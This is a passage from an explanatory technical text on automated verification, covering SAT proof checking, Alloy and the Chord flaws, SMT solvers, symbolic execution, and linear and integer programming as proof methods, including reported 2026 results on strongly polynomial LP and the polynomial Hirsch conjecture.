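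A DRAT proof consists mainly of the learned clauses in the order the solver found them. The checker tests a clause by assuming all its literals are false and propagating. For (¬x2 ∨ ¬x5), it makes x2 and x5 true. The third clause of the example then forces x6, which makes the fourth clause false. This conflict shows that the learned clause follows from the formula. If the proof reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof also lists the clauses the solver deleted, so the checker can drop them too and doesn't slow down as clauses accumulate.

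DRAT also permits some clauses that do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A proof can use these clauses to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, such as "z means a and b". Abbreviations make the format much stronger than resolution, and Cook showed in 1976 that they allow short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas.

In the competition's main track, an "unsatisfiable" answer counts only if a checker accepts its proof within the time limit. An ordinary program first fills in details missing from the proof, and a small, formally verified checker then tests every step. Codel and colleagues report that checking takes roughly as long as solving.

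The most famous large example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had offered a prize for determining whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. A division exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. Their formula has a variable for each number, true if the number is in the first part, and two clauses for each triple, such as (x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5) and (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5).

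The researchers split the problem into about a million cases and solved them on 800 cores in about two days. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described checking the proof again with a formally verified program. Showing that the cases cover every possibility took 12 minutes, and checking that each is unsatisfiable took 2,608 days of processor time. The result still depends on the formula correctly expressing the mathematical problem.

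### Alloy and the small-scope hypothesis

Alloy, a language that Daniel Jackson and colleagues developed at MIT, lets designers describe a design as sets of objects and relations between them instead of writing clauses by hand. The user also chooses a scope, the maximum number of objects of each kind. The Alloy Analyzer translates the design and the negation of the property into a SAT formula. Any solution is a counterexample, which the Analyzer can draw as a diagram. Alloy is an example of lightweight formal methods, which give up full proof for quick, automatic results. Bounded model checking similarly limits the length of a run.

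Suppose we describe a network in which every node has exactly one successor, and we assert that the nodes form a single ring. With three nodes, the successor relation becomes nine true/false variables, one for each ordered pair. The analyser finds a counterexample with two nodes that are their own successors. If we forbid nodes from being their own successors or sharing a successor, the analyser finds no counterexample with up to three nodes, which is Alloy's default scope. With four nodes it finds one, because they can form two separate rings of two.

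Jackson's small-scope hypothesis is that most errors in a design have a counterexample with only a few objects. If so, trying every case within a small scope should find more errors than testing a few large cases. The hypothesis is a generalisation from experience, and a check that finds no counterexample proves only that none exists within the scope. The ring assertion has a counterexample with four nodes, but the Pythagorean division first fails at 7,825.

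The computation needed grows quickly with the scope. With ten nodes, a single relation needs 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ possibilities. A check that finds no counterexample can also be meaningless if the description contradicts itself, because then no network satisfies it and every assertion passes. Alloy users therefore also use the analyser to search for a network that satisfies the description.

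### Flaws in Chord

Small scopes were enough to expose errors in Chord, a well-known protocol for finding data in a peer-to-peer network. Chord's members form a ring, and each keeps pointers to the members that follow it. Computers can join or fail at any time, and maintenance operations are supposed to repair the pointers so that all working members can eventually reach each other again. The paper that introduced Chord won a Test-of-Time Award in 2011.

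The computer scientist Pamela Zave wrote a simple Alloy model of the Chord protocol and found that it was incorrect under its designers' own assumptions. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), none of the seven properties the designers had claimed as invariants held. Zave wrote in *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015) that checking the original claims "was not difficult". Correcting the protocol and proving the new version correct was much harder.

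One flaw Zave found is that the original Chord starts a network with a single member, which is unsafe. She advised people already running Chord to make sure the ring grows to a safe size without anomalies. The corrected protocol is as efficient as the original, and its proof depends on an inductive invariant that does not resemble the seven claimed properties.

Alloy could check the corrected version only for networks of limited size, so Zave also wrote an informal proof for networks of any size. In *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016), she called the automated check an "indispensable backup" because it guards against human error in the proof.

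## SMT solving and symbolic execution

The Alloy Analyzer can translate a design into true/false variables because the user limits the number of objects. Programs work with numbers, memory and calls to other code, and no fixed number of true/false variables can represent an integer of unlimited size. SMT solvers therefore extend SAT solving with theories. A theory fixes the meaning of certain symbols, such as + and ≤, and the solver has an algorithm for reasoning about them. Four kinds of theory matter most for programs:

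- Arithmetic describes integers and real numbers of any size.
- Bit-vectors describe machine numbers, which have a fixed number of bits and wrap around. The formula x + 1 > x is true of every integer but false of the largest 32-bit number.
- Arrays describe memory. If a program writes v at position i and then reads position j, it gets v if i = j and the old contents otherwise.
- Uninterpreted functions stand for code whose details don't matter. The solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so a = b implies f(a) = f(b).

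### DPLL(T)

Most SMT solvers use the DPLL(T) design, where T stands for the theory. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, describe it as a general SAT engine that can be combined with a solver for any suitable theory. The engine treats each basic statement, or atom, as a true/false variable, regardless of its meaning. The theory solver only has to decide whether a list of atoms can all be true at once.

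Suppose we want integers x and y such that x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, x ≤ 3, and either x + y ≤ 1 or x − y ≥ 3. If we label these inequalities a to e in order, the engine receives the clauses (a), (b), (c) and (d ∨ e).

1. Unit propagation makes a, b and c true. The engine guesses that d is true, which satisfies every clause.
2. The theory solver rejects this proposal, because x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 give x + y ≥ 2, which contradicts d. It returns the conflicting subset a, b, d, and the engine learns the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d).
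3. The learned clause makes d false, so (d ∨ e) makes e true.
4. The theory solver rejects this too. From y ≥ 1 and x − y ≥ 3 we get x ≥ 4, which contradicts x ≤ 3. The engine learns (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬e).
5. Propagation has already made b, c and e true, so the new clause is false. There is no guess left to undo, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

The conflicting subsets should be small. The theory solver could have returned all of a, b, c and d in step 2, but in a formula with a thousand atoms, a clause containing every atom would exclude very few proposals. For linear arithmetic, solvers usually use the simplex method, which also identifies a suitable subset when it finds a contradiction.

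A theory solver can also report consequences before the engine guesses. Once a and b are true, it can report that d is false, which avoids the bad guess in step 1. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues call this theory propagation. In the 2005 SMT competition, their solver, Barcelogic, won all four divisions for which it had a theory solver.

Reasoning in some theories requires splitting into cases. For example, a solver reasoning about an array may have to consider both i = j and i ≠ j for two indices i and j. In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed passing such cases to the SAT engine as new clauses, which makes theory solvers much simpler.

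Solvers often handle bit-vectors differently, by translating the whole formula into a circuit and giving that to a SAT solver. This is called bit-blasting. A 32-bit addition becomes a chain of 32 one-bit adders. A 32-bit multiplication needs about a thousand AND gates and many adders, so formulas with a lot of multiplication can be very hard to solve.

### Combining theories

Formulas about programs usually mix several theories. Nelson and Oppen (1979), in *Simplification by Cooperating Decision Procedures*, showed how separate solvers can cooperate by exchanging equalities. Take the formula y = x + 1 and f(y − 1) ≠ f(x), which mixes arithmetic with an uninterpreted function:

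1. Give the mixed term a name, u = y − 1. The arithmetic solver receives y = x + 1 and u = y − 1, and the function solver receives f(u) ≠ f(x). Each part is satisfiable alone.
2. The arithmetic solver derives u = x and passes this equality on, because both solvers use u and x.
3. The function solver concludes that f(u) = f(x), which contradicts its own part. The formula is unsatisfiable.

The method is guaranteed to be correct if three conditions hold. Each solver must decide every list of atoms in its own theory. The theories must share no symbol except equality. Each theory must be stably infinite, which means that any satisfiable formula without quantifiers can be satisfied in a domain with infinitely many values. Without this last condition, the method can fail. Suppose one theory allows only two values and the other theory's part of the formula requires three different ones. If the two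 parts share no variables, the solvers have nothing to exchange, so both accept even though no common solution exists.

According to Dillig's *Decision Procedures for Combination Theories*, almost every theory of interest is stably infinite, including arrays and linear arithmetic. Fixed-width bit-vectors are an important exception, but later methods can handle them. *Combining Stable Infiniteness and (Strong) Politeness* (Sheng, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is enough for one of the two theories to meet a stronger condition, called strong politeness.

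Integers can also force a solver to try several cases. If a = 1, b = 2 and x is an integer from 1 to 2, then x equals a or b, but the arithmetic solver can derive neither equality, so it has to try both. With ten shared variables, there are 115,975 possible combinations of which variables equal each other, so a practical solver must avoid trying them all.

### Quantifiers and decidability

Many specifications contain a quantifier such as "for every". Specifying that an array is sorted, for example, requires a statement about every position. An SMT solver usually handles such statements by instantiation, replacing the variable with particular terms from the formula. Suppose a formula includes the constraints that a[i] ≥ 0 for every i and that a[k + 1] = −3. The pattern a[i], called a trigger, matches a[k + 1], so the solver adds the instance a[k + 1] ≥ 0 and finds the contradiction.

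Each instance follows from the original statement, so a contradiction derived from the instances proves that the original formula is unsatisfiable. But instantiation may never end. For example, given "f(i) < f(f(i)) for every i" and the term f(0), the trigger f(i) matches f(0) and produces f(f(0)), which matches again and produces f(f(f(0))), and so on. If the solver runs out of matching terms without finding a contradiction, it usually can't conclude that the formula is satisfiable, because an instance it hasn't tried might still produce one.

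Whether any algorithm can always give the right answer depends on the theory:

| Theory | Without quantifiers | With quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterpreted functions | decidable | undecidable |
| Linear arithmetic, integer or real | decidable | decidable |
| Polynomials over the reals | decidable | decidable |
| Polynomials over the integers | undecidable | undecidable |
| Fixed-width bit-vectors | decidable | decidable |
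| Arrays | decidable | undecidable |
| Lists and similar structures | decidable | decidable |

Combining decidable theories can make them undecidable when formulas contain quantifiers. For example, linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers becomes undecidable if we add a single uninterpreted function. *Combination of disjoint theories*, by Fontaine, Merz and Weidenbach, shows that some such combinations still have a procedure that eventually refutes every unsatisfiable formula, though it may run forever on a satisfiable one.

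Decidable problems can also take impractically long to solve. In *Reasoning About Recursively Defined Data Structures*, Oppen gave an algorithm for lists that checks a conjunction of atoms in linear time. He also proved that when formulas contain quantifiers, the worst-case time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### What solvers can handle today

An SMT solver can also answer "unknown" or run out of time. Neither outcome is evidence for or against the property. The user may get an answer by adding an intermediate assertion, choosing different triggers or splitting the formula into smaller ones. More time may help after a timeout, but not if the solver answered "unknown" because it had nothing left to try.

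Published results from the annual competition show how much quantifiers matter. SMT-COMP (2025) gave each solver 20 minutes per problem:

| Kind of problem | Solved by the best solver | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, no quantifiers | 3,821 of 3,821 | 100% |
| Bit-vectors, no quantifiers | 10,523 of 10,703 | 98% |
| Linear integers, quantifiers | 234 of 300 | 78% |
| Functions and nonlinear integers, quantifiers | 3,772 of 6,313 | 60% |
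| Arrays and bit-vectors, quantifiers | 1,315 of 2,487 | 53% |
| Functions and data types, quantifiers | 1,714 of 4,426 | 39% |

The rows contain different problems, so their difficulty isn't strictly comparable. Of the 2,541 failures with nonlinear integers, 2,537 were timeouts, according to SMT-COMP's *UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025). With arrays and bit-vectors, SMT-COMP's *ABV (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists 448 timeouts among the 1,172 failures. In the other 724 cases, the solver stopped early without an answer.

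The 2025 competition used almost ten years of processor time, and Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) cut the number of problems for 2026 to keep the competition manageable (*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). In that year's 64-core track, Bitwuzllob won the quantifier-free bit-vector division by a wide margin, according to SAtRes, which helped develop the solver. Bitwuzllob combines the bit-blasting solver Bitwuzla with the parallel SAT solver Mallob. Proofs are less standard in SMT than in SAT solving, but some SMT solvers provide them. The 2026 competition version of SMTInterpol (2026) checks its own proofs and solutions before it answers, except when it reports that a formula with quantifiers is satisfiable.

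### Amazon's access policies

The largest known industrial use of SMT solvers is at Amazon. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that one solver, cvc5, handles about a billion calls a day. Many of these calls concern access policies, in which Amazon's cloud customers specify who may use their data. A policy can contain many rules that allow or deny requests, and a rule that looks harmless may have unexpected effects when combined with others.

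Amazon's tool Zelkova translates each policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. A policy P₂ is at least as permissive as P₁ if P₁'s formula implies P₂'s, which the solver checks by looking for a request that P₁ allows and P₂ denies. The formulas involve strings, regular expressions, bit-vectors and comparisons of numbers. In theory, wildcards make the problem harder than SAT is believed to be, but real policies are usually easy to check. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports a check for public access that took under three seconds for 99.999% of the policies evaluated.

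Amazon's storage service uses Zelkova to block public access to data. If the solver times out before showing that a policy isn't public, the service has to treat the policy as public, which is safe but can lock out legitimate users. A new solver version that is faster on average can therefore do harm if it times out on policies that the old one could handle. When Amazon evaluated cvc5 as a replacement for its predecessor, CVC4, it found that each did better on some problems, so it kept both. It runs several solvers on each query and takes the first answer.

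Amazon also found that most customers won't write specifications. Its Access Analyzer therefore lists who outside the customer's organisation has access, and the customer judges whether each entry is intended, which is much easier than writing a formula. For Cedar, a newer policy language, AWS has used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the translation into SMT formulas is sound.

### Running programs on symbols

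Symbolic execution uses solvers to generate test inputs. James King described the technique in 1976. Instead of numbers, the program runs on symbols that stand for any input. Take this program:

```
if 2*x == y:
    if y > x + 10:
        fail
```

The tool starts with x = X and y = Y. At each branch it explores both sides and records the condition for taking each one. The conditions along a path together form its path condition, and a solver finds an input that satisfies it:

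| Path condition | Outcome | Possible input |
|---|---|---|
| 2X ≠ Y | no failure | x = 0, y = 1 |
| 2X = Y and Y ≤ X + 10 | no failure | x = 0, y = 0 |
| 2X = Y and Y > X + 10 | failure | x = 11, y = 22 |

In the last row, replacing Y with 2X gives X > 10, and 11 is the smallest solution. Random tests would almost never find this failure. For each 32-bit x, only one of the 2³² possible values of y satisfies the first condition, so a random pair satisfies it about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

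Variables hold expressions as the program runs. In the version of the counting program that takes an input n, the path that skips the loop has the path condition N ≤ 0 and ends with y = 0. The specification fails on this path if 0 ≠ 2N, and the solver can return N = −1, which exposes the known bug with negative inputs. For each k ≥ 1, the path that runs the loop k times has the condition N = k and never violates the specification. But there is one such path for every positive n, so the tool never finishes, whereas one loop invariant covers them all.

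This growth in the number of paths is called path explosion. Thirty independent if-statements in a row create about a billion paths. Tools can explore the most promising paths first, or merge paths that reach the same point in the program, although merging produces larger formulas for the solver.

### Concolic execution

Some code is too hard for a solver, or isn't available for analysis at all. Concolic execution, short for "concrete and symbolic", deals with this by running the program on real inputs while collecting the path condition. Patrice Godefroid, Nils Klarlund and Koushik Sen introduced it in 2005 with a tool called DART. On the program above, it might work as follows:

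1. Run the program on a random input, such as x = 5 and y = 7. The path condition is 2X ≠ Y.
2. Negate it and ask the solver for an input with 2X = Y. Suppose the answer is x = 0 and y = 0. This run passes the first test but not the second, so its path condition is 2X = Y and Y ≤ X + 10.
3. Negate the last part. The solver returns x = 11 and y = 22, and the program fails.

If a condition contains something the solver can't handle, the tool can substitute its value from the actual run. Suppose a program checks whether x = hash(y), and y was 7 in that run. Solvers can rarely invert a good hash function, but the tool can keep y = 7, observe the value of hash(7) and set x to that number. It then no longer considers other values of y, so it may miss paths that need them.

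The technique soon worked on real software. In 2008 Cristian Cadar, Daniel Dunbar and Dawson Engler ran their tool KLEE on 89 standard Unix utilities for about an hour each. KLEE's tests covered more of the code than the developers' own tests, which had accumulated over 15 years. On a larger set of 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs. Microsoft's SAGE applied concolic execution to programs that read files, such as image viewers. During the development of Windows 7, SAGE found about a third of all the bugs uncovered by file fuzzing, which means running programs on automatically altered files. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the other methods had already missed those bugs.

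Recent tools add language models. A solver may find bytes that satisfy a path condition but do not form a valid XML file or JavaScript program. Cottontail, a concolic tool from 2025, uses a language model to turn such partial solutions into valid inputs, and it has found six previously unknown vulnerabilities. In August 2025, Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, with Atlantis, a system that combines concolic execution with fuzzing and language models. It is unclear from this result how much concolic execution contributed.

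Anyone can confirm a failing input by running the program on it. Proving that no such input exists requires covering every path, and a single loop can create more paths than any tool can explore. Tools also leave paths unexplored when the solver times out or when they use concrete values for difficult code. They need models of the files, networks and operating system that a program uses, and an incomplete model can hide a failure. Symbolic execution gives a proof if the tool covers every path and the solver answers every query, which is realistic for small programs with strict limits on loops and input size.

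## Linear and integer programming as proof methods

SMT solvers use the simplex method to decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. George Dantzig invented the method in 1947 to find the largest or smallest value of a quantity under such constraints, and finding that value can also prove that a claim holds in every case. To show that a temperature never exceeds a limit, we maximise the temperature over every state the constraints allow. If the maximum is no higher than the limit, none of those states exceeds it. If the maximum is higher, the state that reaches it is a counterexample, provided that the constraints describe the system exactly.

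In a linear program (LP), the quantity being optimized and the constraints are linear, and the variables are real numbers. For example, when the counting program exits, y = 2x, x ≤ 100 and x ≥ 100. Under these constraints, the maximum and minimum of y are both 200, so y must equal 200. The program's variables are whole numbers, while the LP also allows fractions. This is another over-approximation, so the proof is still valid.

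### Duality and Farkas' lemma

Suppose two machines share a power supply. Their loads x and y each lie between 0 and 3 and add up to at most 4. Together they raise the temperature by 3x + 2y degrees, and the rise must never exceed 12.

The permitted loads form a polygon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). If a linear quantity has a maximum on such a region, it reaches it at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge that increases the quantity. Here it can move from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 1), where the rise is 11. Both neighbouring corners give 9, so it stops. This local maximum is also the maximum over the whole region, because the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. If a better point existed anywhere, some edge from the current corner would increase the quantity.

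A short calculation confirms the result without relying on the search. Adding twice the inequality x + y ≤ 4 to the inequality x ≤ 3 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. Any non-negative multipliers that produce 3x + 2y in this way prove an upper bound, a fact called weak duality. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. By strong duality, if the original problem has an optimum, the dual has the same optimal value, so some choice of multipliers proves the exact maximum.

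Farkas' lemma is the corresponding statement for constraints that contradict each other. A system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no real solution exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. In other words, we can add up multiples of the inequalities so that all the variables cancel and a false statement about numbers remains. Take x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1, the conflict that the SMT solver met in its first guess:

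- −x ≤ −1
- −y ≤ −1
- x + y ≤ 1

The sum is 0 ≤ −1. The inequalities with non-zero multipliers are also the small conflicting subset that a theory solver returns to the SAT engine.

Such certificates can be very short where resolution proofs are exponentially long. In the pigeonhole problem with eleven pigeons and ten holes, each pairing of a pigeon and a hole has a variable between 0 and 1. Eleven inequalities require each pigeon's variables to add up to at least 1, and ten require each hole's variables to add up to at most 1. Adding all 21 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. This depends on stating each hole's limit as one sum. If each hole instead has a separate inequality for every pair of pigeons, as in the SAT formula, setting every variable to 1/10 satisfies all the constraints, so the LP cannot show that the problem has no solution.

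### From Klee–Minty to polynomial time

The simplex method usually needs few steps, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it needs exponentially many. A well-known version with three variables is to maximise 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃, where no variable is negative and

- x₁ ≤ 1
- 20x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100
- 200x₁ + 20x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10,000

Dantzig's rule increases the variable that gives the largest gain per unit, so it starts with x₁. It visits all eight corners, with objective values 0, 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. The best corner, (0, 0, 10,000), is one edge away from the start. With 50 variables, the same pattern takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

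Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979. His ellipsoid method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, proved much more practical. They move through the middle of the region of possible solutions, with a penalty for approaching its boundary that they gradually reduce.

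The guarantees for these algorithms are only weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic steps can grow with the number of digits in the input. The ellipsoid method, for example, needs more steps when the constraints contain longer numbers, since these can describe smaller regions. The number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on how many numbers the input contains, and its intermediate results must not grow too long. Stephen Smale included the search for such an algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 20 October 2026) still described it as an outstanding open question. By then, researchers had found strongly polynomial algorithms for special classes, such as minimum-cost flows in networks, and had shown that the usual path-following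 interior-point methods could not be strongly polynomial in general.

### The results of November 2026

On 24 November, OpenAI published one paper giving a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, found by an AI model, and another disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method. The key claims of both papers have proofs in Lean, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

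The Klee–Minty problems show that a particular rule can take a long route even when a short one exists. The Hirsch conjecture is that a short route always exists. In the original wording, which Ziegler (2012) reprints, Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of equations is an upper bound on the simplex steps needed between any two corners. For a polyhedron with n flat sides in d dimensions, the bound is n − d. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the bound by only about 5%. This left open the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in n and d bounds the number of steps needed. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

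OpenAI's construction shows that the distance can grow faster than any polynomial. A simplex method that moves only between exact corners along edges therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every problem, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls the result remarkably strong (Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*), because it holds even if each step may jump between any two corners of the same low-dimensional face. However, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves a polynomial bound for steps that may cut through the interior in circuit directions, which are the directions edges could have if the constants in the constraints changed.

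The disproof has little effect on solvers in use. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and Huiberts points out that real simplex programs depart from the textbook model, for example by slightly perturbing the bounds or costs. The earlier *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* explained the method's speed by arguing that small random changes to the input make slow cases unlikely. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) instead models features of the solvers, such as their tolerances, and proves a polynomial running time under assumptions about how the input is scaled. Huiberts notes that simplex methods with perturbed bounds run in polynomial time, so the disproof proves that perturbation speeds them up.

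The new LP algorithm is a bigger theoretical advance, but it will probably not replace existing solvers soon. Most practical inputs have fairly short numbers, so the dependence on the number of digits that it removes is rarely the bottleneck. The algorithm also leaves the certificates unchanged, because a set of multipliers proves the same bound whichever algorithm finds it.

A third result on Kalai's list, a polynomial-time algorithm for perfect-information zero-sum stochastic games, may matter more for reactive synthesis. Many synthesis tools solve parity games, which can be translated efficiently into these stochastic games. The algorithm doesn't reduce the doubly exponential time it takes to build the parity game from an LTL formula.

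### Integer variables and branch and bound

Linear constraints alone cannot express "either-or", because the solutions of an either-or condition usually don't form a convex region. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds variables that must be whole numbers. Consider the formula from the SMT example again: x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, x ≤ 3, and either x + y ≤ 1 or x − y ≥ 3. If we also assume y ≤ 3, a variable z that must be 0 or 1 can choose between the two conditions:

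- x + y ≤ 1 + 5z
- x − y ≥ 3 − 5(1 − z)

When z is 0, the first line is the original condition and the second becomes x − y ≥ −2, which always holds within the bounds. When z is 1, the roles are reversed. The constant 5 has to be large enough to make a condition hold everywhere within the bounds, which is why y needed an upper bound.

A solver begins with the LP relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement and lets z be any number from 0 to 1. Here x = 2, y = 1 and z = 1/2 is a solution, so the relaxation doesn't settle whether the formula has a solution. The solver then branches on z. For z = 0, the constraints x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 contradict each other, as the certificate above shows. For z = 1, adding y ≥ 1, x ≤ 3 and x − y ≥ 3 again gives 0 ≤ −1. Neither branch has a solution, so the formula has none.

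With 50 such choices there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, and branch and bound tries to discard most of them early. The relaxation of each branch gives an upper bound on the quantity within that branch. For example, to prove that a quantity never exceeds 12, the solver can drop a branch whose relaxation has a maximum of 11.4, even if no whole-number solution reaches 11.4. It never needs to find the exact maximum. If a relaxation returns a whole-number solution with a value above 12, that solution is a counterexample.

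MILP is NP-hard because it can encode Boolean satisfiability. With variables restricted to 0 and 1, a clause such as (a ∨ ¬b) becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. A faster LP algorithm can speed up each branch but doesn't reduce the number of branches. In practice that number is often manageable. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the open-source solver SCIP on problems that earlier versions had solved. The new version finished 888 of 1,046 runs within 90 minutes each, and the average search tree had about 2,700 branches.

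### Cutting planes

Branching may never finish on a problem that is trivial for a person. The equation 2x − 2y = 1 has no whole-number solution, because the left side is always even for whole numbers. But its relaxation has solutions such as x = 1/2, y = 0. If the solver branches on x, the side with x ≥ 1 contains x = 1, y = 1/2. Branching on y then leads to x = 3/2, y = 1, and so on without end. If both variables lie between 0 and 1,000, the search stops, but only after about 2,000 branchings.

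A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. For example, dividing 2x − 2y = 1 by 2 gives x − y = 1/2, which implies x − y ≤ 1/2. Since x − y must be a whole number, we can round the right side down to get x − y ≤ 0, a step called Chvátal–Gomory rounding. This cut contradicts x − y = 1/2, so it proves that no whole-number solution exists. Modern solvers combine cuts with branching, because adding cuts alone can take very long and makes each LP larger.

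### Convex relaxations

Relaxation also works for constraints that contain products, if we replace the set of real solutions with a convex over-approximation. For z = xy, with x and y between 0 and 1, the standard linear relaxation consists of the McCormick bounds:

- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x + y − 1
- z ≤ x and z ≤ y

Each bound holds because the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. For example, (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ x + y − 1. At x = y = 1/2, the bounds allow any z from 0 to 1/2, while the true value of xy is 1/4.

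That gap can cause a false alarm. Suppose x + y ≤ 1 and we want to prove xy ≤ 0.3. The true maximum of xy is 1/4, but the relaxation allows 1/2. We can fix this by splitting the square into four smaller squares and calculating new McCormick bounds for each. Where x and y are both at most 1/2, the bounds give z ≤ x/2, so z is at most 1/4. Where x is at least 1/2 and y is at most 1/2, they give z ≤ x/2 + y/2 − 1/4, which is also at most 1/4 because x + y ≤ 1. The third square is symmetrical. In the fourth, only the point (1/2, 1/2) satisfies x + y ≤ 1, and z is 1/4 there. These four cases prove the claim, but with many variables the number of cases can grow exponentially.

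Semidefinite relaxations are often tighter because they treat the products together. They introduce a matrix of variables that stand for all the products and require it to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of every linear combination, computed from the matrix entries, is non-negative. For example, if a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1, the true minimum of ab + bc + ca is −1. The McCormick bounds treat each product separately, so at a = b = c = 0 they allow all three products to be −1, for a total of −3. A semidefinite relaxation requires that (a + b + c)² ≥ 0. Since the three squares add up to at most 3, the sum of the products is at least −3/2. This bound is enough to prove a requirement such as "never below −2" without splitting.

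The improvement requires much more computation. A full semidefinite relaxation with 1,000 variables has about 500,000 products, and solvers for such problems are slower than LP solvers. Exact certificates are also harder to obtain because the best solution can be irrational even when all the inputs are integers, whereas an LP with rational inputs has a rational optimum if it has one. Verification tools therefore often solve many fast LPs instead of one more precise semidefinite problem.

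### Rounding errors and exact solving

Almost all MILP solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and accept small violations of the constraints. A large switching constant can turn a tiny violation into a wrong answer. If we write 1,000,000 instead of 5 in the either-or example, and the solver treats z = 0.000001 as 0, the first condition becomes x + y ≤ 2. The solver can then report x = 1, y = 1, which satisfies neither original condition. A user can catch this mistake by checking the reported values. A solver that wrongly discards a branch is more dangerous for verification, because its answer looks like a proof.

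One remedy is to do every calculation with exact fractions, but these can grow very long and slow the calculation down. It is usually faster to find the multipliers with a floating-point solver and then check the sum exactly. The multipliers can be slightly off. Suppose that in the machine example the solver returns 1.9999 and 1.0001 instead of 2 and 1. The sum is then 3x + 1.9999y ≤ 10.9999. Because y is at most 3, the missing 0.0001y is at most 0.0003, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11.0002, which still proves that the rise stays below 12. Such repairs require bounds on the variables.

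SCIP 10 has an exact mode that uses safe bounds of this general kind. Hojny and colleagues explain that it calls an exact LP solver when the faster methods fail, and at certain other points in the search. SCIP can write a certificate built from three kinds of step: adding non-negative multiples of inequalities, rounding as in the 2x − 2y example, and splitting into cases as with z = 0 and z = 1. A separate program checks the steps, and a formally verified checker is available. The certificate doesn't cover presolving, the simplifications that SCIP makes before the main search.

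SCIP's exact mode is about ten times slower overall than its default floating-point mode. Of 350 runs that at least one of three configurations solved within two hours, the default solved 342 and the exact mode solved 161. The third configuration, a floating-point version without the features that exact mode lacks, solved 235, so the missing features account for a large part of the difference.

In *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026) solve linear programs without integer variables by increasing the number of digits until the result passes an exact check. They proved that with enough digits and suitable tolerances, the floating-point simplex method makes the same choices as an exact one. Their algorithm can also stop early, once exactly checked upper and lower bounds differ by no more than an amount the user has chosen.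 This is often enough for verification, because a certified upper bound of 11.5 proves that the maximum is below a limit of 12 even if its exact value is unknown.

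## Model checking large and infinite systems symbolically

Symbolic model checkers store sets of states as formulas and calculate with whole sets, which often avoids the state explosion that limits checkers like SPIN. A short formula can describe infinitely many states of a program, just as a few linear inequalities can describe infinitely many points. Symbolic model checkers can therefore also handle programs with infinitely many states, though they may run forever on them.

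A formula can also describe a program's steps. For the counting program, it is "x < 100, x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y + 2", where x′ and y′ are the values after the step. The image of a set is the set of states that its members can reach in one step. To compute it, a tool joins the set's formula to the step formula with "and", eliminates the old variables x and y, and renames x′ and y′ to x and y. The image of "x = 0 and y = 0" is "x = 1 and y = 2". The image of "y = 2x and x ≤ 100" is the same formula, so a single calculation shows that no step leaves this infinite set.

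To find all reachable states, a checker starts with the initial states and adds images until no new states appear. This takes about 100 images for the counting program, but it never ends for the version with an input n, because larger values of n allow longer runs.

### Binary decision diagrams

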